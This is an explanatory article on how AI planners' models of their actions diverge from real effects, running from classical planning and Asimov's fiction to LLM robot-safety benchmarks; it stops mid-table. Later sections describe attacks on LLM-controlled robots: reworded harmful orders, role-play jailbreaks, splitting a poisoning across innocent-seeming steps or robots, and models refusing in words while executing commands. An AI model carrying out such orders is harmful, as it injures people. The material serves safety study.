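# When a Planner Is Wrong About What Its Actions Do: Exploitation by Adversaries, Faults and Search

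## What does it mean for a planner to be wrong about its own actions?

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. An agent's planner takes a description of the present situation and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Vallati and Chrpa (2019), in *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, list urban traffic management, security testing of computer networks and robot control among the uses of automated planning. Because the planner chooses actions before any of them happen, it needs an action model, which describes when each action is possible and what it changes.

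While planning, a planner works only with inferred effects, which are the effects that follow from its model. The actual effects occur when it acts. The two usually agree well enough, and a difference between them is called an effect mismatch. Most mismatches are only a nuisance, as when a robot reaches for a cup that has moved and has to reach again. A few lead to an outcome the planner would have avoided had it foreseen it. Exploitation is the use of a mismatch to reach such an outcome, and it can happen without a person who has bad intentions.

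### The classical action model

The plainest action models come from classical planning, which describes a situation, or state, as a set of facts. A fact in the set is true and anything else is false. In the definition that Vallati and Chrpa give, an action *a* consists of three sets of facts:

- pre(*a*), the preconditions, which must hold before the action;
- eff⁻(*a*), the facts that the action deletes;
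- eff⁺(*a*), the facts that it adds.

The action is applicable in a state *s* if every precondition is in *s*. Applying it removes the facts in eff⁻(*a*) from *s* and then adds those in eff⁺(*a*), which gives the state (*s* \ eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ eff⁺(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions that, applied in order from the initial state, ends in a state containing every goal fact.

Suppose a household robot has to bring someone a drink. Its model contains an action *serve*, whose preconditions are that the robot holds the bottle, the robot is beside the person and the bottle is full. The action deletes "the bottle is full" and adds "the person has a drink". All three preconditions hold in the current state, so the planner can apply *serve*. The predicted state then contains three facts: the robot holds the bottle, the robot is beside the person and the person has a drink. The last fact is the goal,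 so planning ends.

Suppose someone has already replaced the juice in that bottle with cleaning fluid, a household version of the poisoned drink in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The robot's calculation doesn't change. The preconditions still hold, the robot pours, and "the person has a drink" is true, in a sense. The model has no term for the bottle's contents, so it has no false entry about them.

### Predicted result and real result

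Write M(*s*,*a*) for the state that the action model predicts when the agent performs *a* in *s*, and T(*s*,*a*) for the state that really follows. In the classical form M is the little formula above. T has no formula; it is whatever the world does. Most planners that have any concern with safety also apply some check to the predicted state, for instance that nobody is hurt and nothing is on fire. Call the check Safe. The dangerous case is then an action for which

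Safe(M(*s*,*a*)) holds and Safe(T(*s*,*a*)) does not.

Whether a mismatch is dangerous therefore depends largely on the direction of the error. If the model makes a harmless action look harmful, the planner avoids it and the agent becomes somewhat less useful. If the model makes an action look useless, the planner at worst wastes time on it. Vallati and Chrpa deliberately introduce errors of this second kind to study them. In one standard test problem, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. They add a copy of the "drop" action that omits the effect of placing the ball in the room. After this action, the model has the ball neither in a gripper nor in any room. Since the goal requires every ball to be somewhere, no valid plan can contain the faulty action, so the planner's plans stay correct, though its search may slow down. In the bottle example, by contrast, the error makes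 a terrible action look like the right one, so the planner is likely to pick it.

For T(*s*,*a*) to fail in the bottle example, Safe has to mean the check as the designer intended it, applied to the full state of the world. If the check could refer only to facts for which the model has terms, it would also pass a perfectly accurate description of the real outcome in those terms (robot holds bottle, robot beside person, person has drink). For the same reason, execution monitoring, which checks during the run that each action had the effect the plan relied on, would detect nothing wrong in the robot's kitchen if it compared only the facts in the model.

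A smaller complication is that the harm comes when the person drinks, seconds or minutes after the pouring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* treat delayed effects as a separate problem that, to their author's knowledge, nobody has solved. The drinking can be modeled as a further action by the person, but only if whoever builds the model thinks to include it.

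### Five ways in, three ways to exploit

Several steps lie between a person's wish and a change in the world, and a mismatch can occur at any of them. The drink-serving robot example illustrates five.

An error can enter through the task description. If the order reads "bring the orange juice from the left-hand shelf" and the bottle on that shelf holds something else, the planner starts from a false statement, though its reasoning from there may be flawless. An error can also enter through the action model, when an effect is missing, wrong, or impossible to express in the model's language. Finally, it can enter between command and motion. The software may command a gentle tilt of the wrist, but the wrist turns twice as far and the drink ends up in the person's lap. Early planning research neglected actions that an agent executes wrongly, according to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia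 of Philosophy.

The fourth source of error is the objects and surroundings. The command is right and the arm obeys it, but the bottle, the glass or the floor has properties the planner did not expect. The last source is feedback. A sensor that reports a full glass when the glass is empty does not change what the action did, only the planner's record of it, and the planner then chooses its next action for a state that does not exist. This differs from an error in the model and needs a different repair. *Tackling Qualification Problem* (2000) likewise separates two assumptions that can fail independently: that an agent has complete knowledge of the effects of its actions, and that its sensory data are complete and accurate.

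A mismatch can lead to harm in three ways. An adversary can create or find one and steer the agent into it. A fault, such as a worn joint or a mislabelled container, can do the same without anyone intending it. The planner's own search can also do it, even without an adversary or a fault. Suppose the robot chooses among twenty bottles by predicting how much the person will enjoy each. Its model is about right for nineteen of them but greatly overrates the other, a cleaning fluid the same colour as the person's favourite drink. A careless search might miss that bottle, but a thorough one will always pick it, because the model's error gives it the highest score.

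In this scheme, the swapped bottle enters through the objects and surroundings, and the robot doesn't notice it because of a gap in the action model. Whether the swap is an attack or a fault depends on a history that the robot has no access to. It is an attack if a malicious relative made the swap, and a fault if a cleaner decanted the fluid into an empty juice bottle and forgot about it. M(*s*,*a*) and T(*s*,*a*) are the same in both cases, which is a reason to study accidents and attacks together, although the two differ in how likely the situation is.

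### Why no action model is complete

Adding a term for contents to the model and making "the bottle contains juice" a precondition of *serve* fixes the problem for this bottle, provided the robot can also test what is inside. As a general strategy, improving the model in this way runs into difficulties that logicians in artificial intelligence have worked on since the late 1960s, under three names.

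The frame problem is the problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, one giving an object's new colour after painting and the other its new position after moving. Suppose a red object is painted blue in the house and then moved to the garden. Ordinary deduction can't determine its colour, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Adding a rule for every non-effect would fix this, but the number of rules approaches the number of actions times the number of properties. A modest model with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000. The usual solution is a default called the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that the action changes it.

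The technical form of the problem is more or less solved, and the classical action model avoids it because its formula copies every fact that the action does not delete. This is convenient but creates a safety risk, because when a modeller forgets an effect, the model definitely predicts that nothing changes instead of leaving the outcome open. In an example from the same encyclopedia article, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's recorded location. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon's recorded location is now wrong. Many programs are deliberately designed to tolerate errors like this, and revise only the facts that concern the task in hand. Philosophers still dispute how a program could tell in advance which facts will be relevant.

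The spoon is an example of the ramification problem, which concerns the indirect effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the simple example of walking into a room, which brings your shirt in too. A less trivial example in the same entry is a suitcase with two locks that is open exactly when both locks are open. Opening the left lock opens the suitcase if the right lock is already open, and otherwise does nothing to it. So we can't simply list "the suitcase is open" as an effect of the action, because it depends on the rest of the state. The default assumption that things stay as they were has to be dropped for everything the action changes, even indirectly, and for nothing else.

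The qualification problem is the one closest to the bottle example. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with a boat. It seems fair to say that a boat carries the people in it across a river, but it won't if it leaks or has no oars. We can add those conditions, and a critic will then raise another, such as a hawk dropping a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. McCarthy observes that we want to say the boat will serve "unless something prevents it", without listing everything that might.

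The better-known example is a car that fails to start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* (Tenenberg and Weber, 1992) traces it to McCarthy's 1977 paper, but the example in that paper is the boat. *The Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 2001) also repeats an attribution to McCarthy at second hand. The potato example shows that one cannot write down every condition on which starting a car depends. Even with the full list, an agent that insisted on certainty would never drive, because it could not check that every condition still held. As Thielscher remarks, the pipe may become clogged while the driver is walking from the back of the car to the front door.

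Thielscher also distinguishes two ways for an action to go wrong. A strong qualification makes the action impossible, as when the gripper is stuck. With a weak qualification, the agent can perform the action but gets effects other than the expected ones, as when the gripper drops the block. The potato is a strong qualification, and the driver at least notices the failure. The bottle is closer to a weak one but doesn't fit perfectly, because the expected effect does occur and the harm occurs too.

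So a planner has to assume obstacles away. Thielscher has it ignore, by default, any abnormality for which it knows no cause. If the robot has glued a block to the table, the planner must account for the block being stuck, but it ignores the possibility that a block is stuck for some unknown reason until evidence turns up. Tenenberg and Weber object to defaults in general because defaults do not weaken when chained together, so a reasoner that may always assume the battery is charged ends up concluding that batteries never die. They would have the agent keep statistics instead. If the car starts 95% of the time when someone turns the key, then all the obstacles together, listed or unlisted, account for the other 5%, and the chance of two successful starts in a row is about 90% if the two are independent.

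This is sensible engineering, and it may be the best one can do against ordinary bad luck, but both approaches look weak to me against an adversary. The 5% covers potatoes that turn up at their usual rate, and someone who puts one in on purpose does not follow that rate. Such a person also leaves no recorded cause, so a reasonable planner would assume that an abnormality like a swapped bottle hasn't happened.

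### Learned models and the goals people write for them

All three problems stem from the choice of which terms to include in a planning model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these terms normally cover "a very limited subset" of what one could represent, the features that somebody considered important. When people write the model by hand, the person who chooses those features often also sets the goal. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) think this has protected planning systems more than the field has noticed. Because the model and goal were developed together, the goal tended to mention everything in the model that mattered. Once a program learns the model from data, the person who writes the goal may know little about what the model contains.

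They are concerned with side effects, which they define as any change in the real world that executing a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The definition refers to the world, not the model, so it covers changes that M leaves out. They describe several ways a goal can be underspecified. Its author may never have considered that a robot crossing a room could break a vase. The author may also not know which terms the learned model has, or may misjudge what one of them covers, such as how small a thing must be to count as "small". Untrained users may expect the system to fill in the gaps as another person would.

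Two more of their cases apply to the bottle. In one, the model has no terms for the side effect, so nobody can forbid it directly. In the other, the model wrongly represents the side effect as impossible. Klassen and colleagues point out that an explicit prohibition may not help here either, since a plan can respect the prohibition in the model and break it in the world. For example, the robot's plan satisfies the goal "serve a drink and poison nobody" only in the model.

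This is a position paper, and it reports no experiment showing that people write worse goals for learned models than for handmade ones. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. The argument also gives some reason for hope, because a general-purpose learned model might have a far richer vocabulary than anyone would write by hand, with terms for vases and spills that the goal never mentions. A planner could then try to disturb as few of those facts as possible. Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner that takes the animals' goals into account has the truck clean up a few patches. However, the researchers built that example by hand and put the oil into the model themselves, and a planner can avoid disturbing only what its model represents.

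### Kinds of planner

Planners differ in where M is stored and whether a person can inspect it. A symbolic planner uses facts and actions in the classical form, or in an extension that adds durations or uncertain outcomes, and a person can read its action model line by line. A language-model planner is a large language model, a neural network trained on text, that writes plans in words or code. Its predictions about the effects of actions come from its training and aren't written in a list that a person could check.

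Other planners search over a world model, a learned model that predicts future states from the present state and a sequence of actions. The planner tries many sequences in the model and keeps the one with the best predicted result, so the problem with the twenty bottles can arise in practice. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot commands. It need not predict anything explicitly, so the effects it infers are at best implicit in its commands. A world-action model produces commands together with a prediction of the future, for example as images of what the camera should show next. An observer can compare that prediction with the actual outcome, although the prediction and the command may not agree with each other, even though they come from the same network.

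## Where did the idea come from?

Courts dealt with versions of the swapped bottle centuries before anyone built a robot. A poisoner who wants to stay away from the victim needs someone to carry the poison, and most people will carry it only if they believe it is something else. In the 1950s a philosopher and a novelist wrote about much the same situation, for quite different purposes. In 1994 two computer scientists took up the novelist's question and tried to build a rule against doing harm into a planner.

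### The innocent agent

In *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, an English case of 1573, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, meaning to kill her. She passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. The court held the man guilty of murdering his daughter, although he had never meant her to have the apple, and held his wife innocent because she didn't know about the poison.

Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent, and a standard illustration is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted her nine-month-old son George dead. LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a student brief that covers the case under the wrong name, gives the details. Michael handed the baby's nurse, Sarah Stephens, about an ounce of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night as medicine. Stephens thought the baby didn't need medicine and gave him none. She left the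 bottle on the mantelpiece, according to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*. Stephens's five-year-old son found it there and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael argued that the boy, not she, had caused the death. The court treated the boy as an involuntary agent and Michael as though she had given the poison herself.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*, part of a guide to Australia's federal criminal code, sets out the modern rule. The person behind the act must have the state of mind the offence requires for each of its physical elements, and must "procure" conduct by someone else that would have been an offence had the procurer done it personally. Procuring conduct means intentionally bringing it about, which is more than helping with it. A passenger who openly plies a driver with drink assists drunk driving, but one who secretly adds alcohol to the driver's glass procures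 it, because the driver doesn't know he is drunk.

The agent may carry out all of the crime or only part of it. If A sends a dupe to fetch B's goods from a storeroom, A commits theft, although nothing A does looks like taking. If A first posts B a fraudulent order and then sends the dupe to collect the goods, A's lie and the dupe's errand together make up the offence.

*Michael* fits this rule a little awkwardly. The mother asked the nurse, not the boy, to give the dose, so it is a stretch to say that she intentionally brought about what he did. The Attorney-General's Department still uses the case as its leading example. The death is also hard to classify as an attack or a fault, because her scheme had failed until an ordinary household accident completed it.

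The nurse did not suspect poison. She blocked it because she saw no need for the medicine. An agent that does only what the situation calls for will sometimes avoid harms it cannot detect, but only by luck, and only as long as no one else takes the harmful action.

The doctrine determines who is responsible for a death after it has happened, but gives the agent no way to prevent one. It also refers to conduct by "another person", so a deceived robot would presumably count as a tool, like a gun or a trap. Who is liable today for what a robot does is a separate question.

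### The man at the pump

"The boy gave the baby medicine" and "the boy poisoned the baby" both describe, in some sense, the same movements. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example of this kind in *Intention* (1957). In the passage, which the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reproduces, a man moves his arm up and down, pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. In Anscombe's main version, the man knows this and pumps to poison the people inside. Philosophy Talk's *Philosopher of Action* retells the story with Nazis in the house and counts four things he is doing: putting water in a well, supplying the house, poisoning people and killing Nazis. It then asks what changes if he doesn't know some of these facts.

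Suppose he doesn't know about the poison. Anscombe's test for an intentional action is, roughly, whether a certain kind of question "Why?" applies to it. If we ask him why he is moving his arm, he can say he is pumping water, and if we ask why he is pumping water, he can say he is filling the tank for the house. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each answer is often a further description of the same action, so the questions put the descriptions in order. But if we ask him why he is poisoning the household, he can only reply that he didn't know he was. His action is intentional under the descriptions "moving my arm", "pumping water" and "filling the tank", but not under "poisoning the household".

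In the encyclopedia's example, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his own father. The action is intentional under the first description but not the second because he has only the first in mind. Likewise, he believes that he has hit a stranger but not that he has hit his father, although the stranger is his father. Replacing one true description with another after "he intended to ..." can therefore make a true sentence false.

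Anscombe also ties intention to expected results. She holds that someone who does P in order that Q must treat "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. A man who accepts that the pump is disconnected can't go on pumping in order to fill the tank. A planner likewise drops an action that, according to its model, won't lead to the goal. The drink-serving robot's *serve* action can be described as emptying the bottle, giving the person a drink, and poisoning the person, but the robot's model contains only the first two descriptions.

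The comparison doesn't depend on whether a planner has intentions in any full sense, but it is imperfect. The man at the pump may know that he is also tapping out a rhythm with the handle, even though he isn't pumping for the sake of the rhythm. A safety check has to cover foreseen effects of this sort. If a robot predicts that it will break a vase on the way to the door, the check should count the broken vase even though the robot's goal was only to reach the door. So the distinction that matters for exploitation is between effects the planner foresees and effects it doesn't, which is not quite the same as the distinction between intentional and unintentional effects.

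Ignorance is not always an excuse, either. The University of Notre Dame page adds that when we hold someone responsible, we ask whether they knew, or should have known, that a description fitted what they were doing. Its example is a person who intentionally throws a baseball into the air and unintentionally breaks a window. Most people would say he should have looked where he was throwing. For the robot, "should have known" becomes the engineering question of whether it could have found out what was in the bottle at a cost somebody was willing to pay.

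### Robots that cannot knowingly kill

Isaac Asimov published his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders that don't conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) reads the stories as a thought experiment in design and interprets the First Law as preventing a robot from becoming "a tool or accomplice" in a murder, although the law fails to prevent this in a novel Asimov had already written.

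*The Naked Sun* appeared as a magazine serial in 1956 and as a book in January 1957. It is set on Solaria, a planet of 20,000 people who can hardly bear to be in the same room and whose robots do all the work. Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, comes to investigate the murder of the scientist Rikaine Delmarre. Jothan Leebig, an expert on robots, arranged the murder without any robot disobeying the First Law.

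His most direct use of them is a poisoning. Baley is talking by hologram to Hannis Gruer, Solaria's head of security, when Gruer drinks from a poisoned glass. Baley can't reach him and has to call on Gruer's robots to save him. Leebig had used two robots to carry out the poisoning, according to the Asimov Fandom wiki's article on *The Naked Sun*. Baley works out that a criminal can divide a task between robots so that none of them sees enough of it to recognise the harm. One robot adds a liquid to a glass without knowing what the liquid is, and another brings the glass to the table.

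Leebig instructed one of the Delmarres' household robots to detach its arm and give it to Delmarre's wife, Gladia, in the heat of an argument. She hit her husband with it and killed him. The robot was right about the object it handed over but failed to predict what an angry person would do with something that heavy. Baley finds the robot malfunctioning because allowing harm to a human had damaged its brain.

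Leebig's larger plan was to put robot brains into spaceships. Such a ship would carry no crew or life support, and could naturally assume that other ships were the same. It could then destroy crewed ships in battle while believing that it was destroying machines. Nobody would have to trick the robot during the battle, because it would hold the false assumption from the start. Leebig's own death also results from a false belief. Terrified of human contact, he kills himself to avoid arrest by Baley's partner, not knowing that the partner is a robot.

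Baley concludes that people have been misquoting the First Law. In his version, a robot may do nothing "that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being", and may not "knowingly allow" harm through inaction. In the notation of the first section, the familiar version requires Safe(T(*s*,*a*)) to hold, whatever the robot believes. But a robot choosing an action can only work out Safe(M(*s*,*a*)). Baley's version requires only this second check, which the robots were applying all along.

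A stricter law would not have saved anyone in the novel, because the robots already give the First Law absolute priority. Whoever controls what a robot knows also controls, to that extent, what the law permits it to do. Clarke describes a related weakness in Asimov's later books, where a designer can change whom the law protects, without changing its wording, by giving robots a narrow definition of "human" based on, for instance, height or accent.

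Reversing the rule, so that a robot may act only when it knows that no harm will follow, would stop it from even handing someone a glass of water, because it could never rule out everything that might go wrong (the qualification problem). Clarke notes that, in practice, a robot that keeps gathering data before it acts may act too late to help a person in danger.

A novel is not evidence about real machines, and Asimov's plot required his robots to be ignorant. A robot clever enough to run a household might well wonder why it had to take off its arm during a quarrel. A better action model would have prevented that murder, but it would have helped Gruer less if the robots had no way to test the liquid. Today's language-model robots can also miss the harm in a reworded order.

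Asimov also wrote about mismatches where nobody intends harm. In one story that Clarke cites, someone orders a robot to pull a bar towards it "firmly". The robot is far stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism of an experimental spacecraft. Real robots have sometimes had even cruder ways of applying the terms in the First Law. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from a centre for rescue robotics, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it could avoid people, when it was in fact avoiding sources of heat. It would presumably have avoided a radiator too, and might not have avoided a person in thick insulated clothing.

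### The First Law as a planning constraint

In *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked what it would take to make a real planner obey something like Asimov's rule. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

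They considered giving the agent a numerical score for every outcome, but then it might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Having it prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless was also too slow. They settled on two simple conditions that a user could add to an ordinary planner. Let W₀ be the starting situation and W₁ to Wₙ the situations after each of the plan's *n* actions.

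- dont-disturb(C): if C holds in W₀, it must hold in every one of W₁ to Wₙ.
- restore(C): if C holds in W₀, it must hold again in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

The first constraint overrides orders, so the agent should refuse if the only way to free disk space is to destroy protected files. The second gives way to orders and is meant for tidiness, such as closing drawers or recompressing files after use. Both take the starting situation as the baseline, so the agent doesn't have to repair damage that was already there. This baseline also keeps constraints from contradicting each other, because an agent can obey both "don't disturb P" and "don't disturb not-P" by leaving P as it is.

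To enforce dont-disturb, the planner runs a test whenever it considers adding an action. It goes through every effect in the action's description and every constraint, and works out whether, and under what conditions, the effect would break the constraint. Take the rule that every existing file must either remain or have a copy on tape. The delete command has the effect that *paper.tex* is no longer a file, which breaks the rule if there is no copy of *paper.tex* on tape. The planner then has up to four ways to respond:

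- disavow the problem, if the effect was already true at the start;
- confront it, if the effect happens only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false;
- evade it, by arranging for the constraint to survive in another way;
- refuse to add the action, and look for another.

The planner can't disavow the problem because the file exists, and it can't confront it because deletion is unconditional. It can still copy the file to tape first, or refuse. The test takes little computation. For each new action, the time grows with the number of listed effects multiplied by the size of the constraints.

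For restore, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds a cleanup goal for each protected condition the plan has upset. This can fail if the first stage picks an action whose damage cannot be undone, such as poisoning someone, when a cleaner action was available. Weld and Etzioni had not seen this happen in the cases they investigated, which they attributed partly to the fact that most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

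Both conditions rely on the list of effects. Weld and Etzioni assume, as classical planners usually do, that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable results. They also require each action's description to list every change the action makes, which leaves the ramification problem to whoever writes the descriptions.

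The drink-serving robot could be given the constraint that it must not disturb the person's health. Neither of the effects listed for *serve* involves health, so the test finds no conflict and the robot pours the cleaning fluid. A more careful modeller might add a conditional effect that the person is no longer healthy if the bottle contains cleaning fluid. The test then finds a conflict, and the planner confronts it by adding the subgoal that the bottle contain no cleaning fluid. But the planner's description of the initial state lists the contents as juice, so it treats the subgoal as already met and the robot still pours the cleaning fluid.

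Leebig's methods would also get past the test. If several robots each carried out one step of a poisoning, each would check only its own step. Gladia's blow breaks the assumption that only the agent changes the world. A warship whose model leaves out the people aboard another ship would not protect them.

The scheme is still useful, because dont-disturb and restore are a neat way to tell a planner which effects matter. The pothole robot and the file-deleting agent could well have known what they were doing to the road and the files, but nobody had told them that it mattered. That fault is different from not knowing what an action does, and it is probably more common in everyday use. Weld and Etzioni were open about the gap in their scheme, and did not claim to have found the right way to formalize Asimov's law.

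They were even more wary of its second half, the duty to prevent harm. They warned that an agent without complete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking whether something dangerous was happening somewhere. They said the most important question they left open was how to weaken the assumptions that the world is static and the agent's information is complete.

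## How can a harmless-sounding instruction lead a robot to do harm?

Unlike Weld and Etzioni's planner, a language-model planner has no written list of effects to check each action against. It takes an order in ordinary language, usually with a description or picture of the room, and writes a plan. It is trained to refuse requests that sound harmful, but nothing makes it work out what the requested movements would do before it accepts them.

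The drink-serving robot will probably refuse an order to poison a guest, but it may well comply if asked to fill the guest's glass from the blue bottle under the sink, where bottles usually hold cleaning fluid. Nobody has swapped the bottle or lied about its contents. The order describes only the movements and leaves the planner to infer their result.

### The same harm in four wordings

In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording. They wrote each of 100 hazardous household tasks in four ways, from abstract to concrete. One task ranges from "Causing harm to property" to putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on. They gave every version to nine planner designs, all running OpenAI's GPT-4, in a simulated home.

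One design, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. It refused 48% of the most abstract orders and 19% of the most concrete ones. Another, LLM-Planner, refused 63% and 10%. Five of the nine designs refused nothing in any wording. The other four refused least often when the order was closest to something a robot could carry out. The comparison is imperfect because an order to harm property lets the planner choose how to do it, while the order about the eggs does not.

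SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The most cautious design refused 10% of the 300 hazardous orders that specify objects and actions, and six designs refused none. Some planners nevertheless did little damage, and the benchmark offers a way to tell whether this was due to caution or inability. Let θ be the share of comparable harmless orders that a planner completes, and α the chance that it detects the danger in a harmful order it hasn't refused, and so avoids the harm. If the two are independent, the planner completes a share θ(1 − α) of those harmful orders. Subtracting this from θ leaves θα, an estimate of how often it fails on purpose. Refusals and deliberate failures together made up at most about a quarter of cases, and ordinary planning failure was more common in every design.

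GPT-4 is an old model, but the October 2025 version also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much better on long tasks and only slightly better on the other hazardous ones.

### Rewording, persuasion, and refusing in words only

*BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published at ICLR 2025) calls this weakness conceptual deception and distinguishes it from two other failures that also lead a robot to do harm.

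In a contextual jailbreak, someone gets the model to ignore its rules, for instance by having it play a character who has none. The model may still predict the harm correctly. In safety misalignment, the model refuses in words but issues the command anyway. This is possible because many robot systems have the model return a sentence for the user and a command for the arm in the same message. In conceptual deception, the sentence and the command both look harmless, and the model fails to predict the movement's result. Only conceptual deception depends on an effect mismatch, since the other two could succeed against a planner with a perfect action model.

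A small defence experiment in the same paper supports the distinction. Zhang and colleagues added a checker that compares the model's words with its commands, and tried it on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. The success rate of attacks in which the model refuses in words but still issues the commands fell from 36% to 21%. Conceptual deception barely changed, from 60% to 58%, as expected when the words and commands agree. Further training on experience from a virtual environment reduced the success rate of conceptual deception to 49%, but made the other two attacks slightly more successful. Better knowledge of what actions do may therefore help against rewording in particular, though the experiment tested only one small model.

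The main test used 277 harmful requests in seven categories, including physical harm, fraud and sabotage, on five models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Yi-Vision and LLaVA-1.5). The requests led to harmful commands in 24% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, when made directly, and in 49% to 79% when reworded to hide the harm. The team also attacked four published systems in simulation (Code as Policies, ProgPrompt, VoxPoser and Visual Programming) and tested real robot arms directed by GPT-4-turbo. With 35 requests per attack, the arms carried out the harmful action in about 69% of trials on average, compared with 23% for direct requests.

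Persuasion succeeded far less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4-turbo (45% against 83%). The success rate for rewording dropped less, from 65% on GPT-4-turbo to 49% on GPT-4o, and for requests involving physical harm it was slightly higher on GPT-4o (73% against 68%). The company may have trained its newer model mainly against known kinds of persuasion, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

In Zhang and colleagues' own illustration, the reworded order still calls the substance a poison and changes only the verb. A model that can discuss toxicology surely has information about what poison does when swallowed, but it apparently didn't use that information when it processed the order. This suggests a different explanation from the one Zhang and colleagues give, which is that the models have a limited understanding of the physical world because they learned from text.

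All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models. Among newer models that operate software, *AgentBoundary* (2026) finds that GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of tasks that looked routine but that it had no permission to do. This tests whether a model stays within its authority, not whether it understands physical effects, but the tasks' routine appearance rarely led GPT-5.5 to overstep.

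*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that a benchmark called HazardArena tested vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control robots, on pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair involved the same movement, but one was unsafe because of what the object was used for. The models carried out both. The paper itself studies orders that are harmful only because of the reason the user gives. It also cites evidence that training a model to control a robot erodes the knowledge of images and language it started with, so a VLA may lack a fact that the model it was built from had.

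*Inspect Robots* (2026) has begun to test current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, by counting how often they refuse four unsafe orders. Four orders are too few to show much about the effect of rewording.

### Harm divided into harmless steps

Someone can also spread the harm over several orders that each sound like ordinary housework. Suppose the robot is told to pour the harmful contents of the blue bottle into a plain jug on Monday, move the jug to the fridge on Tuesday and serve a guest from it on Wednesday. By Wednesday, the robot can no longer see that the drink came from the blue bottle.

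In the notation of the first section, the planner predicts *s*₁ = M(*s*₀, *a*₁) after the first action, then *s*₂ = M(*s*₁, *a*₂), and so on. If M records after the first action only that the jug is full, every later prediction lacks the information about what is in it. Checking each later action or the predicted final state therefore won't reveal the danger. To predict the harm, the planner would have to record what each container holds, update that record with every pour, and retain it between orders. It would also have to predict that a guest who receives a glass will drink from it.

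Preventing accidental harm requires keeping track of similar information. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rule that a household planner must follow across steps. A step constraint requires a follow-up within a limited number of actions, such as closing a tap within three steps of opening it. A state constraint requires something to be true before an action, such as a bowl being clean before an apple goes in. The planner therefore has to count the steps since it opened the tap and record whether the bowl is clean, neither of which is included in an instruction to put the apple in the bowl.

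A harmful plan is harder to detect when the work is divided between robots, as in the poisoning in *The Naked Sun*. One robot knows what is in the jug and the other knows who will drink from it, but neither can work out the missing fact by reasoning alone. They would need a shared record of where things came from, and an attacker can write to that record too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, cites work in which malicious instructions spread through prompts shared by several robots.

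There is little evidence on whether a planner could detect a plan that someone has deliberately spread over days or machines. SafeAgentBench, SPOC and the newer benchmark CAPSafe don't test this. They give the planner the whole task in a single instruction and measure whether it keeps track of its own steps.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A planner that pours cleaning fluid for a guest may lack the information that the fluid is harmful, or may have it but not use it. These failures need different fixes, because more training data about household chemicals would do little for a model that already has the information.

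*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating them, because it tests the same models on single actions and on whole plans. In the single-action test, the model receives a description of a home and one proposed action, such as wiping a stove burner, and classifies the action as safe or unsafe. The correct answer depends on the state of the home, such as whether the burner is hot. This test has 500 safe and 500 unsafe cases.

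To be tested on whole plans, the model has to complete a household task in a home with about 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. To microwave a slice of potato safely, it may have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid the expired potato, wash the plate, and switch everything off afterwards. Every task has at least one safe solution. A text simulator runs the plan and checks for hazards before each action and again at the end. The model gets a full written description, so its failures can't be due to errors in visual perception.

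Six of the nine models show the range of results. "With help" means the prompt included safety guidelines and examples of safe plans, and the model reviewed its plan before execution.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions accepted | Hazard-free plans, plain prompt | Hazard-free plans, with help | Safe and successful, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 37% | 85% | 78% |
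| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 84% | 30% | 70% | 48% |
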